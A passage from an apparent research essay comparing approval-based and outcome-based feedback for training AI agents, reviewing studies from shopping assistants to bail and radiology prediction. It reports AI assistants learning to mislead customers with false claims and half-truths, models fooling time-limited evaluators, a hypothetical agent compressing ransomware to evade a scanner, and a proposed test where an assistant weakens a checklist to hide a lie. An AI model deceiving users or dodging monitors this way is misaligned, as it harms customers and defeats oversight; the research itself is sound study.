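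The researchers also asked the assistants about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and used the answer probabilities to measure their beliefs. After training, the assistants' claims to customers matched these beliefs much less closely. The researchers conclude that training mainly changed what the assistants reported and had less effect on their grasp of the facts. Such a model can mislead customers and still be a useful outcome predictor if a separate copy, which never sees the sales conversation, makes the prediction.

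*Machine Bullshit* also found that the statements that harmed customers most were often true. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. Such statements lowered a customer's utility by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it, compared with 0.53 for claims made without evidence. (A language model classified the statements, and it agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time.) A fact-checker that looked at one sentence at a time would miss these half-truths. Hindsight feedback should penalise them, because it depends on how the purchase turned out.

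Feedback given in hindsight can fail to reveal a better option that the customer never heard about. In one of the Princeton team's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, option A at $950 and option B at $770, but an assistant trained with hindsight said that only A qualified. The customer bought A, and the simulated outcome would have confirmed that its racks were adjustable. The utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, so the mistake was small, but the feedback would not have revealed it. The researchers call this partial hindsight. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals the full set of information and is easy to provide in a simulated shop but rarely possible elsewhere.

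### Real participants

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States to shop with Llama-3-8B assistants trained with DPO. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with hindsight. The participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

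| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost identically, so a company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that left far fewer customers with regrets. A customer's first rating correlated significantly with the true utility of the purchase for one assistant, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

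The participants were real people, but the researchers didn't ask them to spend money, so their purchases weren't real. The researchers also told them what to look for and showed them replies that the assistants had generated in advance. Participants who didn't buy anything received no new information before giving their second rating.

A separate study checked whether the simulated customers behaved like people. Thirty participants judged each of ten pairs of shops, and the language model agreed with the majority on all ten. It also matched 95% of the participants' actions. Ten pairs are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, since a model that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still match it on all ten pairs about 6% of the time.

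The simulated outcomes were also simple. Checking whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier than predicting how months of conversation with a chatbot will affect someone. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that developers rely on ratings of single responses because these are easy to collect, while longer-term effects are hard to measure and to turn into frequent training feedback. RLHS can produce such feedback only to the extent that a world model can predict those effects.

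### Do human ratings teach models to mislead?

Earlier evidence came from tasks where people could in principle check the answer on the spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on a reward that stood in for human judgement. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is usually a word or part of one) and argued for its answer. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

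For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched the evaluators' judgements almost as closely as the evaluators matched each other.

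| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they hadn't become lazier.

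In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much these results show about ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the model being trained saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When the researchers reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

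They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passages and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain why the original model became misleading.

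Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this and similar flaws accounted for most of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how strongly that incentive shows up in ordinary training.

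*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long articles either. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of poorly informed evaluators. But if the reward model doesn't have the facts, and the model being trained usually doesn't either, training can improve only how convincing the answers sound. The experiment therefore gives much weaker evidence about what happens when both models have the information they need.

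This objection applies less to the RLHS experiments. Their customers couldn't see the products' features either, but that is normal when someone asks for advice, and the assistant usually had the correct information and could have passed it on.

### Why the two methods disagree

RLHS and MONA address errors in different parts of the forecast. RLHS replaces the evaluator's beliefs, B, with a world model's estimate of the true probabilities, P, and leaves the utilities, U, unchanged. Leaving U unchanged was safe in the shopping experiments because the researchers had specified that the customer wanted only a certain feature at the lowest price. In MONA's loan task, the simulated result was accurate, but the reward was wrong because it favoured decisions based on nationality.

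The false claim about the television is a single-step reward hack, which MONA can't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues would deal with these hacks separately, by giving evaluators better tools for judging each response. They object to hindsight because it brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that is told to make money and discovers that it can email ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the designers add a penalty for setting it off. An agent that learns from results may find that compressing the code avoids the penalty, in which case the penalty has made the behaviour harder to detect. An evaluator who rates each step in advance has no reason to favour compressing the code, even if the evaluator has never thought of this trick. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant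 bacteria alive.

RLHS has a partial answer. In its experiments, the assistant gives advice and the customer then acts alone, so the assistant has no later steps in which to exploit an earlier one. An evaluator can also see more than a final score. The loan evaluators could have disapproved if they had seen that two applicants with identical finances got different decisions, but somebody would have had to think to compare them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

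For a shopping assistant that answers one customer at a time, the evidence favours feedback given after the outcome. Training on immediate ratings made the advice worse than no advice, and MONA does not fix that. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent takes many actions and can affect the evidence the evaluator sees later.

### A test of both methods

Neither group used a task in which an agent could both deceive an evaluator immediately and interfere with a later check. A small change to the shopping task would allow both. The assistant would first write the checklist that the customer will use to inspect the television on delivery, and then recommend a model. It could lie about the resolution and leave resolution off the checklist so that the customer never finds out.

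Invented ratings show what each method might teach. The evaluator gives a thorough checklist 0.2 and a thin one 0.1. Before delivery, the customer gives 0.7 for an honest recommendation of an expensive 8K set and 1.0 for a false claim that a cheap set has 8K resolution. After delivery, the honest recommendation still gets 0.7. The rating for the false claim drops to −1 if the checklist exposes it and stays at 1.0 otherwise.

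| When the customer rates the recommendation | Does the checklist step get credit for that rating? | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | No, as in MONA | Thorough checklist, false claim |
| After delivery, using the assistant's checklist | Yes | Thin checklist, false claim |
| After delivery, using the assistant's checklist | No | Thorough checklist, honest claim |
| After delivery, using the shop's full product data | Yes | Thorough checklist, honest claim |

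In the second row, the assistant earns 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for a thin checklist and a false claim, more than the 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 for honesty. In the third row, the assistant gains nothing from preparing a weak check, so it writes a thorough one and then has to recommend a set that will pass. This combines MONA's one-step training with hindsight for the final step. It would fail if the assistant could persuade the customer during that step not to use the checklist. The fourth row is closest to the intended use of RLHS, because the assistant can't alter the evidence about the outcome.

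An experiment could train assistants under all four conditions and then measure how often they lie, what they leave off the checklist and how much their customers' purchases are worth. Real customers should do the final evaluation, because simulated ones might not fall for the same tricks. The researchers could also include a harm that neither the checklist nor the product data covers, such as a television that secretly sells its owner's viewing history. An assistant could do well in the fourth row and still recommend that television if nobody asked about the harm.

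## Studies of past decisions: models of the judge compared with models of the result

Researchers can use records of past decisions to compare forecasts of approval with forecasts of outcomes without training an agent. They fit an approval predictor to what an expert decided and an outcome predictor to what happened afterwards, then check both against the actual results. Psychologists were making such comparisons by the 1960s, with clinicians, admissions committees and students as the judges.

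### A psychologist and a copy of the psychologist

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' judgements of 861 psychiatric patients. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, and used them to rate the patient from least to most psychotic.

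For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then calculated the validity of each set of ratings, meaning its correlation with the diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Validity |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
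| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Linear model fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 25 of 29 cases. When Goldberg built each model from about 123 patients and tested it on the other 738, the model was still more accurate 79% of the time.

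A model of a psychologist's judgments can be more accurate than the psychologist because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, and that variation only makes the ratings less accurate. The model weighs the scores the way the psychologist usually does, but always gives the same rating to the same scores.

Goldberg made this precise with an equation that splits a judge's validity into two parts:

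validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re measures how well a linear model can predict the diagnoses, and Rs how well one can predict the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two models' predictions, so it is high when the judge gives the scores roughly the right weights. C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge sees something real that a linear model misses. The validity of the copy is simply G × Re. With Goldberg's average values, the results are

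copy: 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31

psychologist: 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

(The actual average for the psychologists was 0.28, because a product of averages isn't exactly the average of the products.) Modeling a psychologist's judgments raises 0.24 to 0.31 by removing inconsistency, but loses the 0.05 that came from the psychologist's subtler insights. A model of the average rating did slightly worse than the average itself because averaging 29 people's ratings had already cancelled most of the inconsistency.

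Copying psychologists' judgments can't improve G. If psychologists share a misconception about one of the scores, a model of their judgments will reproduce it, as Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965. The typical psychologist fell 0.18 short of the model fitted to the diagnoses, and copying recovered only 0.03 of that. A modern neural network could also learn the psychologists' subtler insights and recover a little more. The rest of the gap comes from psychologists' consistent habits, which an accurate approval predictor is supposed to reproduce.

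### How much expertise the copy contains

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes presented Goldberg's result alongside four others. Dawes also included models that used neither the judges' weights nor the outcomes. One kind weighted every variable equally. Another gave each variable a random weight, with only the direction of its effect chosen in advance. For each task, Dawes averaged the validity of 10,000 of these random models.

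| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Model fitted to results, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 psychologists diagnose 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 80 Illinois students predict the grades of 90 others | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 41 Oregon students predict the same kind of grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
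| An admissions committee predicts how professors will later rate 111 students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| People estimate values that a formula gives to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The models of the judges were always more accurate than the judges, but models with random weights usually did about as well or better. The judges' skill at weighing evidence therefore explains little of their models' success. Knowing which facts mattered, and whether each was a good or bad sign, was mostly enough. In three tasks, equal weights even beat models fitted to the results, because 90 or 111 students are too few to estimate the best weights reliably.

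Knowing which facts matter is still useful. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors recorded particular features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model could predict survival from the features the doctors had recorded. An evaluator may similarly notice the right things about an agent's plan but combine them badly. The individual observations would then be more useful training data than the overall judgment.

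The result in the fourth row of Dawes's table was also a form of approval, because it came from professors who had since taught the students. That row compares foresight approval from a committee with hindsight approval from other people. The committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were right 74% of the time and the models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had extreme values, and 72% of the new models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right for 80% of the firms.

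Later research found a smaller advantage for experts' models than these examples suggest. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. On average, the models' validity was 0.07 higher than the judges'. The advantage was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, too small to distinguish from zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of the tasks as favouring the models, though their rounded figures show the models ahead in 35, level in six (four of them in weather forecasting) and behind in 11. When they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems, the average advantage rose to 0.23.

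This is a modest argument for using predicted approval with AI agents. A good approval predictor may be slightly better than one hurried evaluator, and it costs much less to consult. Neither advantage helps in the earlier example of the storage deletion, where every evaluator makes the same mistake.

### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied machine learning to decisions with much higher stakes. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The decision depends on predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. This is difficult even for experienced judges, according to Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*.

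Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model to predict defendants' behaviour and another to predict judges' decisions. Following the model of the judges would have produced better results than the judges did, as with Goldberg's psychologists. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they were mostly adding errors, not using valuable information from the courtroom. The model of defendants' behaviour promised large gains. In one simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. ("Crime" in the main analysis means failing to appear in court.)

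These figures are hard to establish because researchers can see how a defendant behaves only if a judge released them. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but the judge released one and detained the other for threatening people in the courtroom. The data don't include the threats, so a model trained on released defendants will predict the same risk for both and underestimate the risk of the one who was detained.

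Part of the solution is to use differences between judges. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 do. The model now picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900. If 40 of those missed their date, detaining all 100 would have left

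released: 900 − 100 = 800

missed dates: 120 − 40 = 80

The model would have released as many people as the strict judge, with 80 missed court dates instead of 100. This comparison requires no guesses about behaviour, because all 900 people were released. But the method can only test decisions stricter than the lenient judge's. The simulated 41.9% cut in jailing is less certain, because it releases people whom judges detained, and researchers have to estimate what those people would have done.

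Judges may also care about more than the result the model predicts. A judge who is especially worried about violence, or about treating racial groups fairly, might seem to be making mistakes while pursuing a different goal. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such goals and found that using the model's predictions could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. However, that depends on how officials use the predictions. Other economists later estimated that a sophisticated algorithm would discriminate against Black defendants in New York, even though its inputs didn't include race or ethnicity.

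Ashesh Rambachan has since estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct given a defendant's characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. A model that predicts those judges' decisions would copy their mistakes.

### What radiologists' grades missed in knee X-rays

Doctors grade the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The standard grades date from studies of white British people decades ago and might miss damage that causes pain in others. Many researchers had instead attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

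In 2021, American researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays alone. The training set had 25,049 images from 2,877 patients, and the test set had 11,320 images from another 1,295. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades.

The network's advantage over the grades was larger in explaining the pain gap between groups. On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Comparing only knees that radiologists had given the same grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of it. Comparing only knees for which the network predicted the same pain reduced it to 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also explained more of the extra pain of patients with lower incomes and less education.

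A model that copied the radiologists' grades perfectly would have accounted for the same 9%. Giving the radiologists more information wouldn't have fixed this, because the relevant signs were already in the images they graded. In the terms used here, those signs were foreseeable but unforeseen. The usual radiological measurements explained only 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the researchers couldn't identify what explained the rest.

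How much of the racial gap the network explained depended on whose results it had learned from. When the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets averaged 4.9 times as much. An outcome predictor can therefore miss the same things an evaluator misses if its training records leave out the people concerned.

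The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because their grades describe visible damage and don't predict pain. But the grades influence who gets surgery. If doctors used the network's predictions to decide which damage counts as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether those operations would help. Neither the grades nor the network's predictions explain most of the variation in pain.

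### Facts and violations

Better predictions of facts don't necessarily give better predictions of what people would condemn. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested a common shortcut for building automated judges, in which developers train a model to recognise the facts a rule mentions, then apply the rule to those facts. For example, if an apartment building bans dogs that are large, aggressive or badly groomed, a program could check a photograph for each of the three and report a violation if it finds any.

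The researchers wrote four such rules, covering dogs in apartments, office clothing, school meals and online comments. They collected 2,000 pictures or texts for each. Twenty people per item answered only the factual questions, without seeing the rule. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. Logically, the two methods should produce the same verdicts.

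People were consistently more lenient when they judged the violation directly. On average, the share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. Telling the first group about the setting, such as an office or a small indoor space, didn't remove the difference.

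Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people see a wrong accusation as worse than a wrong description. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. Asked about its size, they say yes, because yes is more likely to be right. Asked whether the owner has broken the rule, they may consider a false accusation twice as bad as a missed violation. They should then report a violation only if

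probability > 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%

and at 60% they let the dog stay. Their belief about the dog is the same in both cases.

The difference also appeared in models trained on the answers. Models trained on factual labels predicted too many violations and were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgements than models trained on those judgements. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For online comments, training on direct judgements instead of factual labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a much larger model improved it by 2.1%.

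The experiment is evidence for learning approval directly when approval is the target. A developer who combines an excellent outcome predictor with a hand-written rule may get an agent that refuses actions people would allow. The experiment doesn't show that the lenient verdicts were better, because the researchers treated people's direct judgements as correct by definition. The participants all came from one online platform, and they judged clothes and dogs, not the effects of an action.

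### Good decisions with bad results

Foresight approval reproduces an evaluator's mistaken forecasts, while hindsight approval has a different weakness because it also measures luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, together with the results. The students knew that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation knowing that 8% of patients die from it. Whether the patient survives doesn't change how good the doctor's reasoning was.

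Across five studies by Baron and Hershey, students rated a decision maker as more competent, and the thinking behind the decision as better, when the result was good. They were also more willing to let that person decide for them. The students who were asked said that results shouldn't affect such ratings, but the results did affect them.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, all students. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people recruited online, after publicly registering their plan, and found the same bias. They compared separate groups, whereas each student in the original rated decisions with both good and bad results. Their design is closer to ordinary evaluation, where the evaluator sees only what actually happened.

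Luck can hide a bad policy for a long time. With the storage deletion's 4% risk, the chance of seeing no loss in 17 deletions is

0.96¹⁷ = 0.50

and even after 50 deletions it is 13%.

However, outcome bias does less harm in training data than in a verdict on one person. Ratings that rise and fall with results contain information about those results, and good and bad luck average out over enough similar cases. If the evaluator rated each deletion by the money gained or lost, the average would approach the true value of −1,520. Ordinary rating scales don't allow that. Suppose a harmless deletion gets 5 out of 5, a disastrous one gets 1, and leaving the storage alone always gets 4. The average rating for deleting is

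0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 1 = 4.84

so a system trained on these ratings learns to delete. The hindsight ratings in the shopping experiments had less to hide, because a wrong purchase was common and cost little more than a right one gained.

### Actions with no record

The problem with bail data would also affect an outcome predictor for an AI agent. A firm's records show what happened after the actions its staff approved, but not what the rejected actions would have caused. Suppose the staff phone the owner before every deletion, approve it only if the owner says nobody needs the data, and never log the call. Their records might show a loss in one deletion out of 1,000. A model trained on those records would predict a 0.1% risk, and an agent that relied on it would delete storage without phoning anyone, when the true risk of deleting without a call is 4%.

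An approval predictor has an advantage here because it can learn from the decision to reject an action. If the staff rejected a third of the deletions that looked just like this one, the model would learn that approval is uncertain, and the agent would have a reason to ask. To measure outcomes as well, the firm could randomly assign similar requests to stricter and more lenient reviewers, as New York's courts do with defendants. But that would test only actions that at least one reviewer would approve.

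An agent searches for actions that score well, which favours overrated actions. None of these studies involved such a search. Goldberg's patients didn't choose their questionnaire answers to get a particular rating from a model, and the X-rays weren't designed to cause errors in the network. High accuracy on a fixed set of past cases is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the forecast will be for the action the agent chooses.

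New actions may also depend on facts that nobody has thought to record. Dawes's simple models worked because experts had already picked out the variables that mattered. If the firm's data doesn't show which programs read a block of storage, a model using that data can't detect that the payroll program needs it, however its variables are weighted. The network in the knee study learned from whole images instead, and it detected signs that weren't on the radiologists' list. Complete access logs could similarly supply the missing facts, but the network had 25,049 X-rays with a pain score for each, whereas the payroll program runs once a year, so the logs would contain few examples of it.

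## Experiments with expert judges: ratings of plans and code against measured results

Records of past decisions rarely show what rejected proposals would have led to. Researchers can find out by having people carry out proposals regardless of their expert ratings, but this takes a lot of work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out ideas that other experts had already rated.

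### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Experts in language processing had written 19 of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from those topics without learning its source. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each participant wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

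The table gives average scores on a 1-to-10 scale before and after the experiments. The correlations show how well an idea's first score predicted its second.

| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
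| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but none of the differences was significant when each idea counted once. When every review counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty, but the four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent. The firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

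The later scores are also human ratings, so Si and colleagues compared foresight approval with hindsight approval. The effectiveness score comes closest to a measurement, because the second form asked reviewers to compare a method's results with those of established alternatives. A 6 means noticeable improvements on some tests, a 5 means mixed results and a 3 means mostly no better than the alternatives. The AI ideas also lost a point for novelty, which is harder to explain because whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works. Reviewers may have noticed more similarities to earlier work once they had a full paper to read, or disappointing results may have lowered their other ratings, as in the studies of outcome bias.

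The correlations are a more direct test of the forecasts. Among the AI ideas, predicted effectiveness explained about 3% of the variation in the later effectiveness scores, and among the human ideas it explained almost none. AI ideas that the first reviewers found more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores from the later reviewers, though with 24 ideas a correlation that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in eight. The correlations could be low even if the first reviewers had some ability to predict results, because reviewers disagree with each other and only one person carried out each idea, so that person's skill and luck also affected the later score.

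Much of what the first reviewers missed was about the experiments. They often assumed that a method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The later reviewers could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed problems that the first group had almost entirely overlooked, including missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and results that might not hold in other settings.

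Some of these problems could have been predicted but weren't. One AI idea was to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a potentially major contribution. The person who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human ratings. Anyone who had estimated the cost of the original plan could have predicted this change. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, which a search would have revealed.

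Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost their human ratings in this way, but removing those six didn't change the main findings. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, and reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. Poor execution of the AI ideas therefore seems an unlikely explanation.

Selection may be part of the explanation. Systems that produce research ideas often generate hundreds of candidates and keep the ones that look best, which favours overrated ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a related weakness in judging ideas from text alone. It compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs, and giving the judge access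 to related papers didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no evidence that they worked.

### When experts agree but are wrong

The comparison is clearer when experts forecast a result that can be measured. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues showed experts two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a language model's safety training, and asked them to predict which one performed better on most of the tests in a published paper.

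Five experts judged each of 45 pairs from their own area of language research, spending about nine minutes on a pair. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right about only 22 pairs, or 48.9%.

The 75.1% sounds more impressive than it is, because each expert's own vote helps to make the majority. Five coin flips have 32 equally likely results, of which 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two. The average agreement with the majority is therefore

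(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / (32 × 5) = 68.75%

If the experts had chosen at random, however, their average agreement with the majority would very rarely have reached 75.1% over 45 pairs, so they shared some views about which ideas looked promising. If each expert independently picked the more promising-looking idea with probability 0.71, average agreement with the majority would be about 75%. An approval predictor that had learned exactly which ideas look promising to these experts would then correctly predict an individual expert's choice 71% of the time. But it would do little better than chance at predicting which idea worked, judging by the accuracy of the experts' majority choices.

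Judges who share a misconception can agree and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues found that people often preferred mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work. A majority vote can't correct this kind of error, just as Goldberg's models couldn't correct the misconceptions that the psychologists shared.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, so the result doesn't show that they know nothing about which ideas will work. The researchers also describe these pairs as a challenging subset, and nine minutes is little time to judge a method. The best expert on each topic was right 60% of the time, but the researchers picked those experts by their answers to the same 45 questions, which favours lucky guessers. The experiment does show that experts can agree substantially and still forecast very poorly, so a developer can't infer accuracy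 from agreement.

### Training a model on results

Wen and colleagues also built an outcome predictor. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas with known winners and gave it a tool that searched for related papers. The system picked the better idea in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the experts, though the difference could be partly luck. Its 77% accuracy on all 1,585 test pairs is stronger evidence for the system, but no experts judged the full set. Each test pair included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

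The researchers say that models without this training, such as GPT-4.1 at about 51%, did no better than random guessing. But they asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, while one that stuck to its first guess would score 50%. A score of 51% could therefore come from consistent guessing, or from a model that has real knowledge but often changes its answer when the order changes. The rule also makes the trained system's 64.4% more impressive, because the experts saw each pair only once and had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

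Failed ideas often go unpublished, so a model trained on published papers might learn only what successful papers look like. To address this, Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, taken from the project in which researchers had spent about 103 hours on each idea. The system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

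Much smaller models can also learn the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs from public rankings of language-processing methods. It picked the winner in 77.1% of their test pairs, versus 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. They scored the models with the same strict rule about order, and the small model had scored only 20% to 25% before training.

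The main test was easier than forecasting the future, because the training and test ideas came from the same years. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, the researchers' best version scored 67.5%. On rankings from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the version that had scored 77.1% fell to 45.7%, close to GPT-5's 46.0%. Its large advantage over GPT-5 therefore seems to depend on having seen many results from the same field. An agent that manages computing accounts might similarly need records of storage deletions, not just general experience with computers.

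Mule and colleagues also trained versions that had to explain their forecasts, because explanations would help an evaluator decide whether to trust the forecasts. In the version with the best score on the other team's pairs, the explanations shrank during training to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Another version stopped giving reasons. When the researchers penalised it for short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its choice. Rewarding correct forecasts improved the forecasts without teaching these models to explain them, which is a problem for Christiano's hope that AI systems will learn to explain their choices.

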